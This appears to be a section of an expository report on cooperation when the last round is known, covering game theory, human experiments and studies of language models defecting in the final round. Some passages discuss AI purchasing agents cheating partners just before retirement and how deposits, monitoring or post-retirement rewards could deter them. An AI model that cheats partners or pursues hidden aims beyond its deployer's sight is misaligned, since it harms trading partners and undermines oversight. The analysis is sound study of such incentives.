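Kandori (1992) proved a folk theorem for such games in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*. The players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods of overlap are long enough. The theorem assumes nothing about the stage game, so it doesn't require the second equilibrium or the condition on the dimensions of the payoffs that Benoit and Krishna's theorem does.

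Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, studied a model in which a new player replaces a departing one every *T* rounds. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1992), in *Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, gave an exact version of his result. In their version, any achievable average payoffs above the minmax can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough, *T* is large enough, and no player's payoffs are simply a rescaled copy of another's.

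Like Benoit and Krishna's dimension condition, this one lets the players reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender. With overlapping generations, the players can instead wait until the offender has retired and reward the punishers then. As Abreu and colleagues explain, folk theorems that use this delay can hold even if all players have identical payoffs. But longer careers make the wait longer, so the players have to be more patient. In the version without the delay, patience and career length can vary independently once both are high enough.

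*A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) uses a terminal bonus to deter the oldest player from misbehaving. For a number of rounds before it retires, the other players let it earn the highest payoff in the stage game, but only if it has not misbehaved before then. The 5 points on an agent's last Monday in the example above serve the same purpose.

Morooka also shows that players who value early payoffs more than later ones can do better than any fixed outcome would allow. Players get the best terms when young and accept worse ones later, when payoffs count for less in their lifetime average. With the standard payoffs, every player's discounted average can come close to 4.33 points, whereas no single outcome gives both players more than 3.

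People have made little use of these possibilities in experiments. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (2001), in *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*, even recommended grim trigger to their subjects, but most chose safe strategies that ignored what had happened before. Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, compared two types of two-member organization, one that replaced its members one at a time and one that replaced both at once. Newcomers who joined a remaining member did respond to the organization's history, as they should in theory, but this didn't raise cooperation by much.

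### Reputations that belong to a name

A retiring player may have a reason to behave well if it can sell its reputation. David Kreps, one of the economists behind the 1982 reputation models, described how this could work in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). Suppose each seller operates for one period. If a buyer trusts it, the seller earns 1 point by delivering as promised and 2 by cheating. The seller would cheat, so buyers don't trust it.

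Now suppose the seller knows it has only one period, but it can buy an unabused name from its predecessor at a price *p*, and the name can be resold indefinitely. Buyers trust only sellers with such a name. If the seller delivers, it earns 1 point and resells the name for *p*, so its total is −*p* + 1 + *p* = 1. If it cheats, it earns 2 points but nobody will buy the name, so its total is 2 − *p*. Delivering is better if *p* is more than the 1 extra point the seller would gain by cheating.

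This equilibrium is fragile. If buyers never trust anyone, names are worthless, so every seller would cheat, and the buyers are right not to trust them. The arrangement also fails if its end date is known. The last seller couldn't sell the name, so it would cheat, and trust in the name would unravel from there.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) explains why names can keep their value even when the horizon is finite. In its model, sellers differ in quality, and customers can't see when a name changes hands. A good name therefore suggests a good seller, so sellers are willing to pay for one. But there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. If there were, customers would treat a good name as proof of quality, and bad sellers could profit from that trust by buying one. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) uses a related model to show that a name's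 price rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an owner who succeeds in its last period can sell the name for more.

However, being able to sell a name doesn't guarantee that its owner will stay honest until retirement. Filipovich (2000) modeled economies with a finite number of overlapping generations and imperfectly informed buyers, and found that trade in names didn't improve the quality of what people sold and sometimes made it worse.

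An AI developer can keep its product name when it replaces the model behind it, which has an effect similar to selling the name. If the old model cheats in its last week and customers hear of it, the successor may lose business. The developer collects the income from both models, so it has a reason to prevent cheating until the old model's last day, whatever the model's own goals. The gain from sending rejects goes to the deployer, so the developer only has to compare the loss of future sales with the cost of training and monitoring the old model to prevent the cheating.

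This incentive fails if customers think the old model's conduct doesn't predict its successor's. The old model's conduct then has no effect on the new one's sales, so the developer has nothing to protect in the last week. Affonso's comparisons showed that cooperation rates can differ widely between models from the same developer, so customers may have good reason to ignore the old record. They can still use the name to judge things that don't change with the model, such as how carefully the developer tests its products.

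The arrangement can also fail the trading partner if the partner can't see that the model has changed, because it then relies on the record of a model that has been replaced. Suppose the old agent sent good parts on a hundred Mondays and the new one sends rejects half the time. A partner that keeps sending good parts loses 3 points each time it gets rejects. A hidden change doesn't destroy the name's value, and in Tadelis's models it is what makes names tradable. The developer could also exploit the delay before customers notice by switching to a cheaper, less reliable model and earning money from the old reputation.

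Customers may stay with a name even after they see it change hands. *Observable Reputation Trading* describes a market in which customers see every change of ownership and could switch to another firm. Yet in equilibrium, good new owners buy firms from good old ones and keep the most valuable customers. Announcing a change of AI model has the further advantage that partners know when to rerun their tests.

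### Deposits and delayed pay

A player can also have something to lose after its last round if somebody else holds its money. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *q* the chance of getting caught, and *F* the sum the player forfeits if caught. An honest player keeps *F*. A player that cheats gains *g* and keeps *F* with probability 1 − *q*. Honesty is better if

*F* > *g* + (1 − *q*)*F*,

which simplifies to *F* > *g*/*q*. The forfeited sum must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. Cheating a cooperator in the last round gains 2 points, so a player that is certain to get caught must have more than 2 points at stake. If the chance is one in four, it must have more than 8.

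Mistakes raise the required deposit further. If an honest player loses the deposit with probability *f*, the condition becomes *F* > *g*/(*q* − *f*). If the inspection report is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, the deposit has to be more than 2/0.8 = 2.5 points.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how a government can keep its officials from taking bribes over two periods. Suppose an official could take a $1,000 bribe, with a one-in-five chance of being caught and dismissed. In the second and last period, the salary has to be at least $5,000 above what the official could earn elsewhere to deter the bribe. The first period doesn't need a premium, because an official dismissed then would lose the second-period premium. The government can recover the premium by charging an entrance fee when it hires the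 official. The fee works as a deposit, which honest officials get back through their higher pay.

In 1979, the economist Edward Lazear explained why firms might pay workers less than they produce early in their careers and more later. Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year for ten years and earns $80,000 in each of the first five years and $120,000 in each of the last five. Total pay is the same as with a level salary, but a worker who loses the job after five years forfeits $100,000 of extra pay. Lazear used this to explain mandatory retirement, since workers who earn more than they produce will want to stay longer than the firm wants to keep them. A worker who has collected the final paycheck has no delayed salary left to lose, so part of the reward has to come after the last day, for example as a pension.

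The worker must also expect to receive the pension. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply this kind of reasoning to state and local police in the United States and point out that many public pension funds are severely underfunded. The threat of losing a pension is weaker if the fund may be unable to pay it anyway.

In principle, a large deposit can replace most of the monitoring. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites Gary Becker's argument that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. By the formula above, a 1 percent chance of detection is enough if the player would lose more than 200 points. But few players can put up a hundred times their possible gain, and a false accusation would ruin those who did. Anyone who gets to keep a forfeited deposit also has a reason to make false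 accusations, so a neutral third party should hold the money and judge the evidence.

Helland, Hovi and Monkerud (2012), in *Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?*, tested a reward for departing players in an experiment with 80 students. In each period, three players decided whether to contribute to a common good, and one of them was in its last period. A contribution cost 100 units of the experiment's currency and gave each player 60, so the contributor lost a net 40. In half the groups, the two remaining players could then vote to give the departing one a prize of 50 at no cost to themselves. In those groups, 75 percent of the departing students contributed, compared with 15 percent in the groups without the prize.

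The threat of losing the prize doesn't fully explain the difference. Under the theoretical plan, contributions and prizes should both have stopped once anyone shirked. Yet after someone had shirked, 57 percent of departing students still contributed if there was a prize, compared with 7 percent if there wasn't. Some contributed even in the final periods, when everyone knew that computer players would vote against giving them anything. Helland and colleagues suggest that students were hoping to exchange favors or that the prize drew their attention to cooperation. The prize clearly changed how people behaved at the end, but the experiment is weak evidence that the condition *F* > *g*/*q* explains why.

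### What an AI agent could forfeit

An AI agent has no salary or pension. Its deployer has money, however, and will usually still be there after the model retires. The possible incentives therefore differ in who would lose something and in what they assume about the model:

| What is at stake | Who would lose it | What has to be true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A deposit or legal liability | The deployer | It follows the deployer's instructions, or the deployer can catch it when it doesn't |
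| The product name | The developer | The developer can control its behavior through training or monitoring |
| Payoffs from later trade | The agent or its deployer | It takes those later payoffs into account |
| Something it wants after retirement | The model | It has aims that extend past its retirement and believes the promise |

A deposit works without any assumption about the model's own goals. Suppose sending rejects on the last Monday would save A's deployer $2,000, and the partner's inspectors would detect them 80 percent of the time. If the deployer stands to lose a deposit of more than $2,500, it will want its agent to send good parts, and it can instruct the agent to do so or check the crate before it leaves. The deposit has to stay in place until the inspection is over, which may be weeks after the model retires. Unlike a product name, a deposit works even if the two manufacturers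 never trade again.

Liability can do the same, but ordinary compensation may be too low. With the standard payoffs, a partner that gets rejects loses 3 points and the cheat gains 2. If the deployer pays only for the damage, the chance of being caught must be above two thirds to make cheating unprofitable. Liability also has no effect on a deployer that expects to be bankrupt by the time the claim arrives. A deposit avoids this problem because the money is already set aside.

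Both arrangements give the deployer a reason to make the model cooperate, but neither gives the model a preference for cooperating. If the model pursues other aims without the deployer noticing, the deposit doesn't deter it.

An agent that fully adopts its deployer's interests may have no last round. If it tries to maximize the deployer's profits over many years, it will consider that cheating in its last trade could spoil the trade for its successor. *Dynastic Repeated Games* analyzes a similar case where each player cares about the later members of its dynasty. If everyone can see the whole history, the game is equivalent to one between players who never leave. But if the deployer tells the agent to maximize savings until its retirement date, the instructions create a last round.

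To give the model itself something to lose, the developer would have to promise a reward that the model wants and would receive after its service ends, such as the preservation of its weights. (A later section covers what developers have promised and how models respond to news of their replacement.) The model would have to value the reward more than *g*/*q*, with *g* measured by its own aims, and believe that the developer will keep its word when the model can no longer do anything about it. The reward would also have to depend on the model's conduct. A promise to preserve the weights of every retired model does not work as a bond, because a model can't lose the reward by cheating.

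A shared reward becomes a weaker incentive when many instances run at once, because an instance that expects the others to lose the reward anyway has little reason to behave well to keep it. Suppose 1,000 instances will all lose the reward if any one of them is caught cheating, and each act of cheating has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If each of the other instances has a 0.1 percent chance of cheating, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them gets caught, so the reward has to be about 1.6 times as large as for a single instance to deter cheating equally well. If each has a 1 percent chance of cheating, the chance that none gets caught falls to 0.7 percent, and the reward has to be about 150 times as large.

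## How people play when the last round is known

People who know which round is the last usually defect in it. They rarely defect from the start, even though backward induction implies that selfish players would. In most experiments on the question, students play a prisoner's dilemma on computers for a fixed number of rounds with one partner, called a *match*, and earn money according to their points. They then play another match of the same length with a new anonymous partner. In most of these experiments subjects play many matches, so they can learn how matches tend to end.

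### What changes with experience

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 subjects play 25 matches of ten rounds each. Experienced subjects typically cooperated until shortly before the end. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that the share of play in this experiment that showed cooperation followed by lasting mutual defection rose from 17.8 percent in the first five matches to 95.6 percent in the last five. The average round in which subjects intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25.

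At that speed, the first defection would have reached round one after about 43 more matches, though Selten and Stoecker left open whether it ever would. The averages are also less reliable than they look, because the two economists partly inferred intentions from subjects' written comments and the group they averaged over changed from match to match.

James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) saw the opposite trend. Their 14 subjects played 20 matches of ten rounds, and the average round of first defection rose with experience, from 1.5 in the first match to 5.5 in the last.

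*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), the article to which the appendix belongs, explains how both results can be right. It reanalyzes the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a *threshold strategy*, in which they cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 29 percent of play fit such a strategy in the first match and 79 percent in the last.

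A subject may always plan to defect from round five but, in early matches, often defect sooner by mistake. Her average first defection then comes before round five, and it rises to five as the mistakes stop, although her plan has not changed. Once most people play threshold strategies, their thresholds begin to move earlier, because the best reply to a partner who will defect in round eight is to defect in round seven. An average over all matches combines the two changes, so it can rise or fall depending on which is faster.

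The results are much clearer for the last round, when few players cooperated. In the final match of nearly every treatment in the reanalysis, 12 percent or fewer did. The two exceptions, at 23 and 27 percent, were the games in which players gained the least by cheating.

### Why unraveling is slow

Embrey and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which more than 200 students played 20 or 30 matches each. Matches lasted either four or eight rounds. Players always got 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. In the "easy" game, a lone defector got 63 and the victim 22. In the "difficult" game, the defector got 87 and the victim 5.

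A long match makes it more worthwhile to try cooperating. A player who uses grim trigger against someone who always defects loses points only in the first round, however long the match. If the partner uses grim trigger too, every extra round adds to the gain. Researchers had often assumed that people cooperate more in long matches because they can't reason back through so many rounds, but these incentives also favor cooperation.

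Embrey and colleagues measured this by the probability a player must assign to the partner using grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for both strategies to earn the player the same on average. In a ten-round match with the standard payoffs, grim trigger gets 30 points against itself and 9 against constant defection, while always defecting gets 14 against grim trigger and 10 against itself. The two strategies do equally well if the probability is 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. The required probability is 20 percent in a four-round match and 100 percent in a two-round match.

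The table gives this required chance for the four versions of the experiment, with the cooperation rates in matches 16 to 30:

| Version | Required chance | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

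The payoffs were chosen so that the required chance was the same in the long difficult match and the short easy one. If the number of reasoning steps mattered much by itself, people should have cooperated more in the long match, but first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. A longer match seems to encourage cooperation mainly by raising what a cooperative pair can earn.

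Cooperation unraveled slowly in the easy eight-round game. Among matches where cooperation didn't break down immediately, the most common round for it to end moved one round earlier every ten matches. Meanwhile, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent and stayed there until the experiment ended.

To see where this might lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated a thousand matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 percent even after all those matches, while cooperation fell to 20 percent in round four and 1 percent in round eight. In the other three versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10 percent. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played with the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 percent within 50 matches, so how quickly the same learners gave up depended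 on the payoffs. In the easy game, a player who picks a threshold a round or two away from the best one loses little and so has little reason to change it.

The results of a simulation that extends 30 matches to a thousand depend heavily on the learning model. People might change their minds in ways that don't show up in a 90-minute session.

### Four weeks of daily matches

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) kept the same people playing for much longer. They recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Over 20 weekdays, 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round matches each, with a new random partner for every match.

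Cooperation in rounds nine and ten fell during the first week, as the earlier experiments would suggest. After about the seventh day, the distribution of first defections no longer changed significantly from day to day. Participants knew how long the whole experiment would last, yet matches on the final day still began with high cooperation.

The reason seems to be a minority whose thresholds didn't move. From the seventh day on, 36 of the 94 players cooperated until their partner defected in at least 80 percent of their matches. They earned significantly less than the others every day from the second onward. A single session would have exaggerated their number, since some people began this way but gave up after several days of being cheated. One person who gave up described defecting in round ten at first, later in round nine and finally in round eight.

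Steady cooperators can stop the unraveling because a player who defects too early loses the points it would have earned by cooperating with them longer. Suppose, with the standard payoffs, that 40 percent of partners cooperate until cheated and all the others defect from round nine on. Counting from round eight, a selfish player gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points by defecting at once and 6.8 on average by waiting until round ten, so it still gains by defecting before the others. But if the others all defect from round eight on, the selfish player does better by waiting until round ten, even though it is cheated more often. Counting from round seven, defecting at once earns 8 points, while waiting until round ten earns 14 against a steady cooperator and 5 against anyone else, or 8.6 on average. Selfish players therefore have no common round in which to start defecting, and their first defections spread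 over the last few rounds. In the experiment, their first defection came in round 8.2 on average once play had stabilized.

In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation survived 4,000 matches when 40 percent of the players were steady cooperators. Without any steady cooperators, the first defection moved back to round one within 400 matches. The critical share of steady cooperators was about 10 percent.

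Mao and colleagues' simulation gives a more optimistic result than those of Embrey and colleagues, where removing the most cooperative students made only a limited difference. But Mao and colleagues' simulated cooperators never give up, whatever happens to them, so the simulation doesn't test whether real ones would last for 4,000 matches. The direct evidence is 14 daily sessions of stable play over almost three weeks, under favorable conditions. First-round cooperation exceeded 80 percent on the first day, compared with 40 to 60 percent in most earlier studies, and participants could have worked out that they would meet the same people again.

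### Fixed and random endings compared

If a known last round damages cooperation, people should cooperate more when chance decides the end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) compared matches of exactly two or four rounds with matches that ended at random but had the same expected length. The random matches had a 1/2 or 3/4 chance of continuing after each round. First-round cooperation was much higher in the random matches. In the fixed four-round matches, the first-round cooperation rate had fallen to about a third by the last match.

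Other comparisons found a smaller difference or none. Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace (2012) compared games with a known end, an unknown end, and random ends with high and low continuation probabilities, and average cooperation did not differ significantly. Longer games produced more cooperation. The ending rule may have mattered so little because subjects played only one match and had no chance to learn how matches end.

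The result can reverse when players may change their move at any moment instead of once a round. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2015) found that cooperation was then at least as high with a fixed end as with a random one, because subjects learned to put off defecting until closer to the known end. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) also found far more cooperation in a continuous game than in one of eight rounds. A player who can respond almost instantly loses very little if the partner defects first, so has less reason to defect before the partner does. Friedman and Oprea explained this with Radner's epsilon-equilibrium, in which players ignore small gains.

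People look for a last round even when the end is random. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had subjects play against a computer program, and the subjects knew it would follow grim trigger. They also knew the probability that the match would continue after each round, which was constant within a match. Anyone maximizing expected earnings should have cooperated in every round if that probability was above 1/2, the same threshold as with the standard payoffs, and defected in every round if it was below. Of 350 people in three samples, six did so throughout 24 matches.

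Many subjects cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, although the chance of another round had not changed. In a sample of 100 students, the estimated probability of cooperating was 12 percentage points lower in round three than in round one, and 19 points lower in round four. Among 149 online workers, a clear drop appeared only in round five, and in a third sample of 101 students, who played longer matches, the decline was less regular. Duffy and colleagues think that subjects were trying to guess the last round, which they call "end-timing". Some of these defections may be errors, since people who can't follow the rules of the game produce similar patterns. But in the first two samples, end-timing became more common with practice while obvious errors became rarer.

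One student lost points by guessing badly when a match would end. The match had a continuation probability of 0.85, and such matches last 6.7 rounds on average. The student cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth, but the match ran for 15. Each round paid 75 points for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting against a cooperator and 30 for mutual defection, so the student earned 765 points instead of the 1,125 that mutual cooperation throughout would have earned.

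When people play each other, cooperation may also fall because players expect their partners to defect soon. Pairing subjects with a program that never defects first rules out this explanation. The subjects acted as though the hazard rose from round to round, and such a rise can itself cause cooperation to break down.

People also cooperate less than the theory allows when the end is random. Duffy and colleagues use a 2018 survey of experiments with human partners to calculate that first-round cooperation after 25 matches is about 63 percent at a continuation probability of 0.7, and 16 percent at 0.1. Caution may explain part of the shortfall. With the standard payoffs, a player who is certain the partner will use grim trigger earns more from grim trigger than from constant defection once the continuation probability is above 0.5. If the player thinks the partner is equally likely to use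 grim trigger or constant defection, that threshold rises to 0.6.

### What reputation, learning and limited foresight explain

Reputation theory predicts that selfish players will cooperate for longer if their partner is more likely to be a steady cooperator. Andreoni and Miller tested this with four groups. One group kept the same partners for ten rounds, and a group of "strangers" changed partners after every round. Players in the other two groups might face a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a 50 percent chance in one and a 0.1 percent chance in the other.

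Cooperation was highest with the 50 percent chance and lowest among the strangers. By the end of the session, in every group except the strangers, more than 60 percent of subjects cooperated in round one, over half still did so for at least six rounds, and fewer than 10 percent did in round ten. Kreps and colleagues' model predicts roughly this pattern. Cooperation with the 0.1 percent chance did not differ significantly from cooperation among ordinary partners, presumably because subjects already suspected that some people would return cooperation.

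The theory does less well when the partner's type is no secret. Caleb Cox and colleagues (2015) ran a game in which one player moved first in each round and the other replied. In some matches, they showed the first player how the second had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have removed the doubt that gives a selfish player a reason to build a reputation, yet cooperation went up. (People may react more mildly to such records than the perfectly rational purchasing agents whose cooperation collapsed after tests.)

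The players in Kreps and colleagues' model also work everything out before the first match, so the model doesn't explain why play keeps changing over twenty or thirty matches. Learning explains these changes, including the disappearance of erratic early defections, the sharper drop in the last round and the slow movement of thresholds. It also explains why the speed of change depends so much on payoffs, since people learn faster from large losses than from small ones.

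Limited foresight is the best explanation of why thresholds move one round at a time instead of jumping to round one. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) had people play in teams of two and recorded their discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier. They didn't consider that their opponents might be making the same plan. The teams were doing one step of backward induction, which they repeated from match to match as experience changed their guess.

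In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects what they expected their partner to do and found the answers generally accurate. The subjects also expected play to develop differently in games with a fixed end than in games that ended at random. People thus seem to anticipate the endgame fairly well, and to respond to the defection they expect from their partner without considering what their partner expects from them.

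## How language models play when told which round is the last

Knowing which round is last completely changes how some language models play and hardly affects others. In ten-round games, some models cooperate in the last round more often than not, others cooperate for nine rounds and always defect in the tenth, and a few defect from the start. To run these games, researchers describe the rules in a *prompt* (the text a model receives), ask for a move, add the result to the text and ask again.

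### Ten-round games with 25 models

Affonso's April 2026 comparison, the largest, covers 38 games, including ten games of cooperation. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating a cooperator earns between 4 and 7 points. In three others, players contribute to a common fund. Most of the games last ten rounds. The prompt gives all earlier moves, the total number of rounds and the current round number, so the model doesn't have to count. The options are labeled with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

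Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and scripted opponents, five times per pairing. The nine larger models played only scripted opponents, once for each combination of game and opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma there were 13 scripts, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant defection and random play. The table gives the share of games in which a model cooperated in a given round:

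| Model | Developer | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
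| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round far more often than experienced human players do. Its 56.9 percent corresponds to 41 of 72 games, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 45 and 68 percent. (The paper's notes on method give a much smaller sample for the larger models, but the percentages fit the higher count.)

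Opus 4.6's average cooperation rate of 56.9 percent in round ten probably understates how willing it was to cooperate. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. If it kept to those rates in round ten, the average would mean that 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. The whole decline since the early rounds could then be retaliation against opponents scripted to defect, rather than endgame defection. A breakdown of round ten by the opponent's previous move would settle the question, but Affonso's tables don't include one.

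Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine but never in round ten. It cooperated as often in round nine as in round eight, so its last-round defection didn't spread to the round before. A partner that knew this would do best to defect in round nine.

Affonso interprets this as the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues described. The explanations Gemini 3 models wrote with their moves fit this reading, since they used words like "trust" and "reputation" through round nine and "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. But the same play is the best plan against a partner certain to play grim trigger, and a model could choose it for that reason without considering what its partner believes.

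GPT-4.1 also defects abruptly in the last round, so the pattern is not limited to Google's models. Its cooperation rate falls almost as sharply as theirs, from 47.1 percent in round nine to 1.5 percent, though the paper gives it less attention. Affonso reserves the label "strategic exploiter" for models that cooperate more than half the time in round nine, and GPT-4.1 falls just short of that threshold.

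GPT-5 Nano cooperated no more than 2.7 percent of the time in any round. Its opponents were less cooperative than those the larger models met, but that doesn't explain its low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after an opponent had cooperated.

The last-round rates combine several games, and theory doesn't predict defection in all of them. In one, each player takes up to 50 units from a shared stock, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. With two players, taking 35 each is an equilibrium even in a single round. A model that shows restraint in round ten of this game may be making its best reply.

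### Changes from one version to the next

Model size alone doesn't explain the fall from 50.3 percent cooperation for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, because cooperation also fell steeply among OpenAI models of the same size. Across the cooperation games, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 38.5 percent of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3 percent. Among the smaller Nano models, the rate fell from 15.1 percent for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

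By the figures in Affonso's paper, a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a purchasing agent that defects about twice as often, in 94 percent of rounds instead of 50, and cooperates an eighth as often. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new agent would defect 33 times as often.

Cooperation followed no steady trend across the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 percent and GPT-5.4 48.4 percent. The rate for Google's models rose for several generations, then fell from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

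Models with similar overall cooperation rates can also differ in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 69.0 and 70.9 percent of all rounds, but in round ten, the last, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 28 of 87 games and Sonnet 4.6 in 53 of 90. A trading partner that had tested only the average would have missed this difference, which matters most in the last exchange before an agent retires.

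Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer flagship models since these tests. Cooperation changed so much from one version to the next that the figures are a poor guide to what the current models would do.

### "Exactly ten rounds" and "at least ten rounds"

Affonso always told the models how long the game would last, so the comparison can't show how knowing the length affected their play. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, telling them in one version that it would last at least ten rounds and in the other that it would last exactly ten. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each played against itself and the other four, for a total of 15 pairings.

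All five models cooperated in every round when told the game would last "at least ten" rounds. When told it would last "exactly ten", four of them still did, but GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each game and then defected.

Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models applies backward induction. The four that cooperated to the end didn't take the first step, defecting in the last round, which requires no belief about the partner. GPT-5 is a less clear case because it defected only in round ten, which is the best plan against a partner that retaliates. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o always defected after a partner had cheated them, and Llama did so in about three cases out of four. GPT-5 would have gained by defecting a round earlier only against a copy of itself.

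Testing whether GPT-5 can carry the backward induction further would require telling it that its partner will certainly defect in round ten and seeing whether it then defects in round nine.

The experiment is small, with five pairings for each model. The researchers used settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so repeating a game would have added little. Affonso's sample includes successors to several of these models, and they play differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in every last round in Pal and colleagues' study, while Gemini 3 Pro never did in Affonso's. The two studies used different prompts and opponents, however, so the change of version may not fully explain the difference.

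### Random endings

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the probability that a game will continue. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They used the answers to infer each model's strategy, which they could check against theory. They repeated this with an added sentence saying that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of ending after each round.

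Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers every time. It used a strategy called *Forgiver*, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. Two players who use it always cooperate. A partner that always defects gets 5 points in the first round, 1 in the second, when Forgiver retaliates, and 5 in the third, when Forgiver cooperates again. This pattern repeats, so the partner earns 6 points every two rounds, the same as from steady cooperation, but gets the larger payoff first. If the game might stop after any round, defecting therefore earns more on average, and Forgiver is no longer an equilibrium strategy. With a 50 percent chance of stopping after each round, constant defection earns an average of 7.3 points and cooperation earns 6.

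Llama ignored the probability too, but it happened to use grim trigger, which is an equilibrium whenever the continuation probability is at least 1/2, so its strategy was an equilibrium at all four settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, by contrast, changed their play as the expected game got shorter. Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after it had cheated its partner and after mutual defection. Both changes are in the direction theory predicts, but neither model's strategy was an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is therefore weak evidence that a model reasoned its way to it.

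According to Pal and colleagues, an earlier study by Elif Akata and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 defected in every round whenever the prompt mentioned a termination probability, even a very small one. No calculation of future payoffs justifies this. By contrast, GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, kept cooperating in Pal and colleagues' games.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a match would end after each round in evolutionary tournaments, where strategies that earn more points become more common. They entered older models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside ten classic strategies. According to Pal and colleagues, the Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, Claude forgave readily, and OpenAI's models were relatively cooperative.

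### Smaller models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) asked whether models react to the round they are in or only to the kind of game. Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-1 player makes the best reply to someone who doesn't think strategically, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. A *static* player stays at the same level throughout a game.

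Teo used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the main game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group as a whole gains.

In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model did respond to how the game would end. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt stated that the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round than when the game had ten rounds. The random game would last only five rounds on average, so a longer game doesn't explain the higher contributions.

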